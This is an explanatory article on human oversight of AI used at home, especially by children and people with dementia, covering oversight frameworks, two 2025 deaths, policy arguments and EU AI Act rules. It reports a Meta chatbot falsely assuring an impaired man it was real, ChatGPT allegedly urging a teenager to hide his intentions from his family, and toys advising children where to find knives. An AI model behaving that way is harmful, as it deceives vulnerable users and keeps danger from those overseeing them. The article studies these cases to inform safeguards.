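# Human oversight of AI in the home and for children, older adults and other vulnerable users

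## What human oversight means in a home

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement that lets a person understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system while it is in use. Most research on it concerns workplaces such as hospitals, cockpits and welfare offices, where employees monitor systems whose errors can injure people or deprive them of benefits. AI is now used in homes too, including by small children and adults with dementia. In a home, the person overseeing the AI (the supervisor) can be the user, a relative, a paid carer, a doctor or an employee of the company that sells the product.

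### The AI that households use

Some household AI mainly talks. A general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions on nearly any subject. Companion chatbots keep up a continuing, emotionally personal conversation. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment, 12 of whom used a companion chatbot. Most of the 12 had mild impairments or lived alone. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa answer spoken requests and run other devices in the house (Chandra and Navneet, 2025, *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*).

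AI toys, such as Folo Toy's stuffed teddy bear Kumma, contain a voice chatbot. In 2025, the US consumer group PIRG tested Kumma and three other toys for children aged 3 to 12. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that some of the four would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth or advise a child on where to find matches and knives, and that some had few or no parental controls. *AI Toys* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, rates such toys an unacceptable risk.

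Other household AI systems take actions. People with type 1 diabetes can wear an automated insulin delivery system, which reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump by itself. AI agents are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal on their own. An agent told to restock the kitchen can choose the groceries, fill the basket and pay. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list unauthorised payments among the things that can go wrong. The company 1X sells early access to NEO, a humanoid robot that does housework, for $20,000. The first deliveries to private customers are due at the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. If NEO has not learned a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, according to The Robot Report.

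A supervisor's ability to catch mistakes depends on whether the AI talks or acts. Bad advice usually does harm through the person who follows it, so that person has a chance to doubt it first. That chance protects a five-year-old much less than an adult. When the AI itself gives a wrong dose or makes a wrong payment, nobody has a chance to stop it unless someone has built one in.

### Ways of overseeing

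Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use automated insulin delivery to illustrate the four tasks of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. To understand the system, the user has to know that it sets the background dose alone, even at night, but depends on the user to report meals. Monitoring means looking at the glucose reading and its trend several times an hour. The user corrects the system by overriding a dose it suggests, and stops it by suspending the automation and dosing by hand.

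A supervisor can approve each action before it happens, watch the system run with the power to step in, or set limits in advance and let the system work within them. The insulin system combines all three. The user accepts or rejects the suggested dose at mealtimes, watches the background dosing, and relies on settings that a clinic chose beforehand.

Approval requires a person to sign off on every risky step, and this check weakens with repetition. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one mostly harmless action after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Watching requires someone to be present or an alarm to alert them. An insulin pump has an alarm that can wake a sleeping parent, while a toy without parental controls has no such alarm.

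Limits require the least day-to-day work from a supervisor. 1X, for instance, promises "no-go" zones that NEO will never enter. But a limit covers only what somebody foresaw, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to an agent, because developers build agents to be flexible. Limits also go out of date, and a setting is closer to a product feature than to oversight if nobody checks whether it still suits the person.

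In conversation, a household mostly loses the protection of approving outputs in advance, because no parent can check each sentence before a child hears it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers live supervision potentially the most consequential kind of oversight, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Its paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), was written with decisions about benefits, credit and medical care in mind. In a chat, an output takes effect almost immediately, so a household can only limit what the chatbot will discuss and monitor the conversation, either live or from a record afterwards.

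### What a supervisor needs

The most exact account of when oversight works comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call a supervisor effective if and only if that person meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the supervisor can really change what the system does, or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
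- **Epistemic access:** the supervisor knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the supervisor is in a fit state of mind, can keep paying attention, and can carry out a decision once it is made.
- **Fitting intentions:** the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the interests of the user and of others.

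Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together are what make a person morally responsible. It follows that a mother who could not have known what a toy said to her son is not morally responsible for failing to stop it, whatever the manual told her to do. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

A supervisor needs knowledge, attention, time, authority and a working means of intervention. According to Gaube and colleagues, knowledge requires that the right information is available and that the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly. A parent with a full transcript of a month's chats has the information, but may well have neither noticed what matters in it nor understood it correctly. Gaube and colleagues also divide intervention into whether the supervisor is able to act, which takes permission, skill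 and willingness, and whether a suitable action is available at that moment without unacceptable drawbacks. The EDPS stresses time and training. It wants supervisors to see examples of the system failing before they start, since research has found that this makes people less inclined to trust the machine blindly.

Attention is the hardest part of oversight to keep up. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it affects experts as well as beginners. In one experiment that the EDPS cites, radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely when a system works well, because people can then reasonably attend to other things. People at home will rarely check a voice assistant that has been right all year.

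### Why a home is different from a workplace

Writers on oversight nearly always assume it takes place in an organisation. The rules are also written for organisations, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues say oversight requires somebody to name the supervisors, train them and give them a place in an organisation. The EDPS recommends giving supervisors fair pay, healthy hours, enough time for each review and, for critical decisions, a second person to check the first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating and satisfying work makes supervisors more likely to want to do it well.

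Hardly any of this applies to a family. Nobody appoints a parent to supervise a chatbot or teaches them to recognize its failures, and for much of the day the parent is at work, asleep or in another room. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of overseeing agents now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the tools to do it. The same person has to get the shopping done and supervise the agent doing it. Those aims conflict because every careful check uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

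A household can also have several supervisors with no clear arrangement between them. *A Human-Centred AI System for Multi-Actor Planning and Collaboration in Family Learning* (2026) reports interviews with 12 carers from seven families about helping children with schoolwork. In five of the families, more than one adult did the tutoring, commonly parents and grandmothers, and they coordinated very little. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, so it cannot establish how common this is. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a company's hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated supervisors would each leave the job to the other. That risk is probably at least as high for a mother and grandmother who have never discussed how to divide the job.

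The home has some advantages. A parent knows the child better than any employee could, and most relatives want the person they look after to be safe, while office staff with targets to meet may have other priorities. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, in which staff approved automated debt notices without proper review because management wanted volume. Families more often lack information, time and working controls than good intentions.

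### Who can supervise, and what they can see

The **user** sees the whole exchange as it happens. A user with diabetes can also compare the number on the screen with how shaky they feel, which nobody else can do. The user does not see how the system arrived at its output or how it behaves with other people. The user may also be the person at risk.

**Relatives and carers** know what is normal for the person. They may notice that a child has stopped sleeping, or that a father has paid the same bill twice, but they see the AI's role only if they are in the room or the product shows them a record. The parents in the family-learning interviews responded by restricting independent use and deciding themselves how AI was used for homework, which works as long as an adult has time to sit with the child.

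**Company staff** can look across many users, find faults that show up only in the aggregate, and change the product for everybody. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, to distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. But an employee reading a chat log cannot be sure whether the person typing is nine or forty, or whether someone at home has already called a doctor. A robot's remote operator sees much more of the situation, though 1X deliberately limits what the operator sees. The Robot Report mentions that 1X's NEO robot can blur the faces of people it deals with.

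**Outside professionals**, such as doctors and school nurses, have expertise that relatives usually lack. A diabetes clinician can read weeks of data, spot that glucose rises after every dinner and adjust the settings. But the log may leave out a bout of flu or an afternoon of football, and the clinician is not there overnight.

Insulin delivery has some of the best oversight of any AI use in the home. All of these people take part, medical device authorities regulate the product, and the manufacturer provides initial training. Few other products have similar oversight, although clinicians often recommended the cognitive training tools that 15 participants used in the study by Meng and colleagues. Clinicians don't prescribe talking teddy bears, which can end up in homes where only the child supervises their use.

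### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is less able than a typical adult to notice, judge or resist an AI system's errors or influence, because of age, impairment or circumstances. Such a user is also poorly placed to supervise the system. Sterz and colleagues assume that a supervisor knows what a stop button is and can operate a computer. A four-year-old or an adult with severe dementia may not. Most consumer AI relies on its users to supervise it, so oversight is most likely to fail for the people who most need it.

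Age is a simple test of how much oversight a user needs, and a fair one for small children. Young children are especially susceptible to "false trust and friendship" with AI toys, according to an advisory quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). But children's abilities grow quickly. The toys that PIRG tested are for ages 3 to 12, and a setting that protects a child at one end of that range will be useless or insulting to a child at the other.

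Age is a less reliable guide to cognitive ability in older adults than in children. Most older adults have no cognitive impairment, and the degree of impairment varies among those who do. Of the 45 people in the study by Meng and colleagues, all aged 60 or over, 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. Among those the researchers interviewed directly, the oldest was 77 and mildly impaired, while a 64-year-old was moderately impaired. The researchers selected participants deliberately, so these figures can't be generalized to all older people, but they do show that age would have been a poor way to group these participants. This matters because the safeguards that supported people with severe impairment could restrict the autonomy of those with mild impairment.

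Some vulnerability is unrelated to age. Chandra and Navneet include neurodivergent people, whose ways of communicating differ from those that most AI systems are designed for. Vulnerability can also be temporary. Sterz and colleagues list severe sleep deprivation and the influence of substances among the things that take away a supervisor's self-control, so an adult who usually manages a chatbot or a shopping agent well may sometimes be unable to.

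## Arguments for requiring a human supervisor

When a vulnerable user cannot supervise an AI system, the law can require someone else to do it. A weaker response is to offer a control or alert that the household may switch on or ignore. Two deaths in the spring of 2025 can inform the choice between these approaches, because both families have made public much of what they knew at the time.

### Two deaths in 2025

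Horwitz (2025) reported the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters article based on interviews with his family and the chat transcript. Wongbandue never regained his full mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. On Facebook Messenger, he had been writing to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. The chatbot flirted with him, assured him it was real when he repeatedly asked, and gave him an address in New York.

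On 25 March he began packing to visit a friend in the city. Linda suspected someone meant to rob him, since he no longer knew anyone there. She tried to talk him out of it, put their daughter Julie on the phone, distracted him with an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who told Linda they could not stop him leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. He set off for the train that evening, fell near a car park about two miles away and died three days later. When the family opened Messenger the day after the fall, Linda did not know what she was looking at, but Julie saw at once that the messages came from an AI.

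Wongbandue's family noticed the danger, wanted to help and had most of a day to do so, but they did not know who had invited him. A relative who had seen the messages could have told him that Billie was a chatbot, though he might not have believed it. Meta could have acted earlier. In a transcript of only about a thousand words, Wongbandue conveyed that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he asked whether Billie was real. An employee alerted to his condition or his question could have ended the exchange before he set out. Meta declined to comment on his death, and Horwitz reported no lawsuit over it.

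Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents knew he had social anxiety, but not how severe it was or that he was turning to a chatbot for companionship, according to School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health*. His father, Matthew, told a US Senate subcommittee that the family thought ChatGPT was a study tool (Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). They found the chats about a week after his death, while looking through his phone for signs of bullying. They had missed the danger even though Adam's mother, Maria, is a social worker and therapist (The New York Times, *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*). They had not tried to restrict his use because they saw no reason to, and ChatGPT had no parental controls at the time, according to Raine (2025), in *Questions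 for the Record*.

Adam allegedly told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in December, roughly four months before he died, and OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content, Fortune (2025) reported. Nobody from OpenAI contacted his parents. If those systems were running while he typed, as his father believes, a reviewer could have stepped in at each flag.

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). In an order dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen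 Murphy joined the case with 11 others and paused all of them until a trial judge could take over (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it.

By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge was only starting to plan the litigation, which could last years, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, which it expects to become part of the same proceeding. The courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

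### The user cannot detect the error

Some users cannot reliably tell when a chatbot is wrong, but another person often could. If the main check on a chatbot is the user's own doubt, these users need someone else to check its answers.

The Wongbandue case fits these premises closely. The letters "AI" appeared in small type beneath Billie's name, next to a blue check mark that Meta uses to signal an authentic profile. The chat opened with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. When Wongbandue raised his doubts with the chatbot, it gave him a false answer.

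Optional supervision would probably not have helped him. A man who cannot tell that a chatbot is deceiving him is unlikely to see that he needs protection from it, and Linda had not known that such chatbots existed. This supports requiring a supervisor, but only for people whose judgement is impaired, and somebody has to identify them first. A relative is the best supervisor when the error concerns the user's own life, such as a friend who does not exist. Few relatives could spot a plausible mistake about drug interactions, so a doctor or pharmacist would need to check for those. Some errors can be caught without a supervisor. Meta, for example, did not have to read anyone's chats to know that Billie was not a real woman.

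### The user cannot fully consent to the risk

Adults are generally free to take risks that others think foolish, if they understand those risks. Young children and some adults with impaired judgement cannot understand or weigh the risks of a chatbot that flatters them and remembers what they confide. On this argument, someone entitled to decide for them should agree before they use one.

For children, the argument from consent supports a mandate and gives the decision to parents, who already make such decisions about medical treatment. But it requires only permission at the start, which is much less than supervision. Permission also means little if the parent misunderstands the product. Matthew Raine wrote that the family would never have let his son Adam use ChatGPT if they had known it could build emotional dependency. Adam first used it for homework, and a parent who had agreed to that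 would not have agreed to what the chats became. Parental consent would be meaningful only if the company warned parents plainly and asked again when a child's use changed.

The argument is much weaker for older adults, because a wife or son has no automatic right to decide for them. Wongbandue had no diagnosis, and even the police could not keep him at home. Unless a court or another lawful process has given someone that authority, the lack of full consent justifies supervision only if the person accepts it, ideally while still well enough to choose who will help. Critics who start from rights and dignity would limit supervision further.

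### Use is private, so nobody else notices

People in trouble often get help because a friend, teacher or colleague notices a change. Conversations with a chatbot give other people very little to notice, so unless someone is shown the danger, it may stay hidden until it is too late.

Sophie Rottenberg's family, like the Raines, discovered this only afterwards. Sophie died by suicide in February 2025, and neither her therapist nor her best friend had known how serious things were. Her mother learned months later that Sophie had been confiding in ChatGPT, MPR News (2026) reported. In Adam Raine's case, the chatbot added to the secrecy. His father testified that when Adam thought of letting his family see a sign of his intentions, ChatGPT urged him not to (Raine).

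These cases show that a therapist can miss the danger in their own child or in a patient they see every week. They cannot show how often families notice in time, because such families seldom make the news. An alert that parents had to switch on would have done little for the Raines, who thought their son was studying. The company is the only party that can see all these conversations, so the argument supports requiring it to look for signs of serious danger and report them to a person who can help.

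The argument for a human supervisor does not support sending parents every transcript. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, told Horwitz that seeking advice without judgement from a chatbot is not inherently bad. A teenager who knows that a parent reads everything may take the conversation somewhere else.

### Someone must be answerable

When a product contributes to a death, someone should have to explain what happened and remedy what they can. A chatbot cannot do that, and nobody would demand it of a child or a confused man. The law should therefore name a person or company responsible for doing it.

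Requiring a human supervisor gives people someone to hold responsible when an AI causes harm. Making the role optional would defeat this purpose, since few people volunteer for blame. But someone can be answerable for harm without having watched it happen, as a company is when it pays damages. Naming a parent as supervisor is also not enough if Sterz and colleagues are right that responsibility requires both knowledge and the power to act.

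OpenAI has far more power over ChatGPT than any parent does, but it disputes how much it can know about its users' plans. In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If liability depends on what a company knew, the company has a reason to avoid learning what its users plan. Requiring trained staff to review serious flags would remove that reason. This seems the best argument for requiring human supervision rather than only holding companies answerable.

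### Companies gain from engagement

A provider benefits when people keep talking to its chatbot, and safety measures interrupt those conversations. Without a requirement, the provider will tend to supply less oversight than its users need.

The evidence on Meta comes from current and former employees, who told Horwitz that the company's chatbot policies reflected its emphasis on boosting engagement. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. The evidence on OpenAI consists largely of accusations in court. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, claiming that it used flattery and imitation of human emotion to build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Profits do not depend only on engagement, though, since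 fifty lawsuits are expensive and a reputation for endangering children drives customers away.

The most direct argument for a mandate is that a company with mixed motives should not decide whether oversight happens. If oversight were optional, the company would design the control and choose how prominently to advertise it. The same argument counts against leaving supervision to the company's own staff, although only they can see private conversations. A sensible division of labour would have the company detect danger, a regulator set the thresholds and audit the results, and a relative or clinician hear about serious cases.

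### Would a mandate let companies off?

When a senator asked Matthew Raine what parents should look out for, he answered that shifting responsibility to parents for a dangerous product is "offensive, and it's ineffective" (Raine). Once the law makes parents responsible for supervision, a company can blame a parent who missed something, and parents who work nights or don't understand the technology would be the easiest to blame.

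Legislators could avoid much of this burden by putting the duty on the company. The company would have to build the controls, pay the reviewers and send the alerts, and a parent's failure to use a control would be no defence in court. But I doubt any statute could remove the burden altogether.

Relatives, and perhaps judges, will expect a parent who receives an alert to act on it, and a parent who misses one may feel guilty about it.

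### False reassurance

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against oversight requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have a say.

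Green wrote about governments, but the objection applies at least as strongly to homes, where supervisors have no training. A father with a monitoring app may allow a chatbot he would otherwise have forbidden, and then rarely open the app.

Later writers have mostly tried to repair oversight rather than abandon it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that supervisors may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes checks on them. Such checks suit a public agency or a company's review team better than a family. The four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues are more useful at home because they help distinguish a supervisor who can reduce a risk from one who only holds the title. A mandate could build on these conditions by requiring evidence that supervision works. Before relying on parental alerts, for example,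 a provider would have to show in trials with ordinary families that parents receive them, understand them and respond in time.

Families can also be falsely reassured when there is no supervisor. The Raines trusted what they thought was a study tool, and the state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents (Bernard and Hendrix). Green's objection is therefore a weak argument for keeping things as they are. His own remedy, applied to the home, would keep a product away from small children until its provider could show that the oversight worked.

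### Safer design instead of supervision

Julie Wongbandue thinks her father would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not told him it was real. If she is right, banning chatbots from making that claim would have protected him without a diagnosis, a vigilant relative or a reviewer. Matthew Raine wants a firmer rule for minors, which would bar ChatGPT from discussing self-harm with them at all. In their lawsuit, his family accuses OpenAI of using technology to block requests for copyrighted material but choosing not to use it to block conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law).

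Design should be the first remedy for behaviour that is bad for every user, such as pretending to be human. But designers protect the people they have in mind. After Reuters asked questions, Meta removed the guidelines that permitted romantic role play with children but kept those that permitted it with adults (Horwitz). The change would not have protected Wongbandue, because he was an adult.

Some alleged harms are also hard to prevent by blocking topics. The family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, blames his death on about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT (Tech Justice Law). A filter for explicit talk of self-harm might have missed most of them. A warning inside a chat also reaches only the person in danger. Even if ChatGPT did tell Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, none of those messages reached his parents. Better design would leave supervisors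 with fewer cases, but in some of them the user would still need another person to know about the danger.

### A duty of care on companies

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Some of its supporters see it as an alternative to mandatory supervision. Legislators would make a company liable for carelessness and let it choose among redesign, staff review and alerts, rather than deciding themselves who should supervise whom. The company is well placed to choose because it knows its product best.

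Courts have become more willing to hold technology companies responsible. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). The plaintiffs suing OpenAI make similar claims about products designed to encourage dependency, although the March cases did not concern chatbots.

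A duty of care has serious drawbacks as a substitute for supervision. Courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt, and they move slowly. Eleven months after the Raines sued, the judge was still working out how the litigation would run. Families also have to prove causation, which is difficult when the person had been struggling for years. A company unsure what counts as reasonable might do too little, or protect itself by monitoring everyone.

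A general duty of care and a specific rule on supervision work better together. Under the general duty, a company could not give parents a dashboard, see that hardly any of them open it, and do nothing more. The specific rule would make that duty easier to enforce. If the law required a trained reviewer to assess a serious flag within a set time and contact someone who could help, a family could use the company's own records to show a breach, though it would still have to prove that the breach contributed to the harm.

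The balance between them should depend on the user. A child usually has a parent whom the company can contact and who has authority to act. For an adult like Wongbandue, who was waiting for a screening and had the right to leave his own home, more of the protection has to come from the duty of care.

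## What the law requires, and of whom

AI laws in the EU, China and several US states impose duties on companies and leave families largely free to decide how closely they supervise AI at home. A father who never checks what an AI toy says to his son breaks none of the laws described here. A few of these laws require a person to act, for example by approving a treatment plan, but most require only that a tool exist, such as a stop button or a parental dashboard.

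### Providers of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the most detailed duty, but it covers only high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the current text, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable a supervisor to:

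- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The words "safe state" matter in a home because switching a device off can be dangerous. A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin all the time, so stopping an automated insulin system cannot just mean turning off the pump. The system has to hand over to something the user can manage, such as a fixed background dose.

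Most of the list concerns what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. Awareness of automation bias relates to self-control, but a provider can do little about an exhausted supervisor. Nothing in the list concerns the supervisor's intentions.

A provider can meet the duty by building measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a system used in a hospital, the provider might build in an alarm and specify that a nurse should review the settings on every shift. Article 26 of the Act then requires the hospital, as deployer, to give that job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

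### Private users have no duties

The deployer's half of this arrangement does not apply to people who use AI privately at home. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer to exclude anyone using an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. A separate provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal.

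Under the AI Act, a home-care agency that installs a high-risk monitoring device in an old woman's flat is a deployer and must assign someone suitable to oversee it. If her daughter buys the same device and checks it at weekends, neither she nor anyone else in the family has that duty. The European Commission's *Recital 13* page acknowledges that a system may affect people other than its deployer. The mother is such a person, but the Act gives her daughter no duties towards her.

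Exempting families is sensible, since the alternative would be to inspect homes and fine relatives. But the exemption means that a provider can count only on the measures it builds into the product, not on those it leaves to the deployer. The provider can write in the manual that a relative should read the activity log every evening, but the relative doesn't have to do it.

Article 14 arguably already takes account of oversight by untrained relatives, because oversight measures must suit the "context of use". A provider that sells to families knows there will be no trained nurse on shift, and should find it hard to defend a design that needs one. But the five abilities listed in the article are for people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and in a family nobody assigns it. Regulators or courts will have to settle how much a provider may expect of an untrained relative.

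### Which household products are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment and exam marking and are mostly outside the home. To be high-risk because of a product, the system must be a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

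The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of the safety test in July 2026. A component still counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. But the Omnibus adds that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. It also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

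The change is narrower than it sounds, because a convenience feature is still covered if its failure could endanger a person. A feature whose failure could only damage property, such as a carpet, is apparently no longer covered.

The best guide to borderline cases is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). They date from May, two months before the Omnibus, but treat safety functions in much the same way. They are only advice, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

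A talking toy is the hardest case. The guidelines say that an AI system recommending music in a connected toy is not a safety component, because a poor recommendation endangers nobody. Conversation is riskier. The European Commission treats incorrect outputs as a possible malfunction and counts psychological trauma as harm to health. The AI in a toy that tells a child where to find matches or knives, as some did in PIRG's tests, could therefore qualify as a safety component. The manufacturer might argue that the toy was working normally and had merely given a bad answer.

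An AI filter added to block such answers would qualify more clearly, because its purpose is to prevent harm. This gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to say the filter keeps conversations "on topic" rather than advertise it as protection. They would then have a better chance of avoiding stricter rules, at least until someone shows that a failure would be dangerous.

The assessment test is less of an obstacle for toys. EU toy law requires an outside examination unless the manufacturer follows harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has officially recognised) covering the relevant safety requirements. Using this exception does not take a toy out of the high-risk category. Under the Omnibus, the manufacturer may still assess the toy itself if it also follows recognised standards or specifications for the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. A high-risk toy may therefore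 be sold without an outside examination.

A toy could also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A toy bear would probably be high-risk if it judged a child's mood from the sound of her voice, but probably not if it used only her words.

**A fall detector** easily passes the safety test because its purpose is to limit the harm from a fall. Whether it is high-risk therefore depends on the assessment test, and the result of that test depends on how the manufacturer sells the detector. Medical device law usually requires an outside assessment of software that monitors patients or informs their treatment, so a detector sold as that kind of medical device would normally be high-risk. A smartwatch with the same function, sold as consumer electronics, would mainly fall under the EU's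 radio equipment law. The guidelines note that manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves. Under the Omnibus, an outside assessment required only for other reasons, such as radio interference, does not count.

An older man could therefore rely on either device to call for help, but only one would have to meet Article 14, and he is unlikely to know which.

A general chatbot is usually not high-risk. It is not a toy, a medical device or a machine, and ordinary conversation is not on the list of high-risk uses. A chatbot sold to treat depression might fall under medical device law, but a teenager confiding in a homework helper does not change the provider's intended purpose. Article 14 would not have applied to the product at the centre of the Raine case.

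Most smart appliances, including fridges, televisions and washing machines, also fall outside these requirements. A system that learns when a family likes the heating on is a convenience, but one that controls combustion in a gas boiler could cause carbon monoxide poisoning if it failed. The European Commission names smart door locks and child locks as possible exceptions, particularly where children or vulnerable users are involved. A lock that keeps a confused person from wandering out at night needs to be judged differently from one used for convenience.

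### Later dates, and separate rules for robots

The Omnibus delays the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The delay has a practical justification, because providers would have had trouble showing compliance without standards to follow, but it leaves families without the protection of these rules in the meantime.

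Products already on sale may remain exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A talking bear launched in July 2028 could stay on sale for years under this exemption. Much will depend on whether replacing the language model behind its voice counts as a significant change, because toy makers can update that model without changing the physical toy.

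The Omnibus treats household robots separately by moving machinery into a part of the AI Act's product list where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must provide a consistent level of protection, so an EU buyer of a robot like NEO should have similar rights to oversight if the robot's AI is high-risk, though robot safety standards will determine much of what that means in practice.

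### Testing whether oversight is effective

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and checks of this can be quick or thorough. In a quick check, an inspector goes through a list to see whether the product has a stop control and whether the manual describes known failures and warns about automation bias. This will catch a product with no controls, but it will also pass one whose stop control is four menus deep in an app that the carer has never opened.

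A more convincing test would involve the people who will supervise the product. For a fall detector, testers could recruit families like those who buy one, install it in their homes, and stage failures without saying when. They might disconnect a sensor, simulate a fall that the device misses, or trigger several false alarms before a real one. They would record whether the supervising relative noticed, understood what had gone wrong, chose a suitable response and carried it out in time. A comparison group using the device without its oversight features would show whether those features helped.

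The trial's value would depend on how it is run. Engineers' relatives in a quiet laboratory will do better than a son who gets the alert during a night shift. False alarms need to come before the real alert, because they teach people to ignore the next one. It hardly matters that every family can find the stop button if most take two days to notice a disconnected sensor.

Trials like this would be expensive for a small toy company, and a software update could make the results out of date. A reasonable compromise would be to check every product against a list and require trials only where the provider relies on a relative to control a serious risk. The AI Act does not set out such a scheme, but it requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 14. Those guidelines and the missing standards could specify what evidence a provider must produce.

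In a private home, then, Article 14 requires a tool to exist and to be usable. It does not require anyone to use it.

### Toy manufacturers

Toys also have their own safety law in the European Union, the Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), which covers products for play by children under 14. It replaces a 2009 directive and entered into force in January 2026, but its main rules apply only from 1 August 2030, according to MediaLaws' *Talking Toys*.

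The regulation contains no specific requirements for AI. Its introductory recitals leave the hazards of AI to the AI Act, which imposes its strictest requirements only if the toy is high-risk. A talking toy that narrowly fails the safety test for high-risk status could therefore miss the specific protections of both laws.

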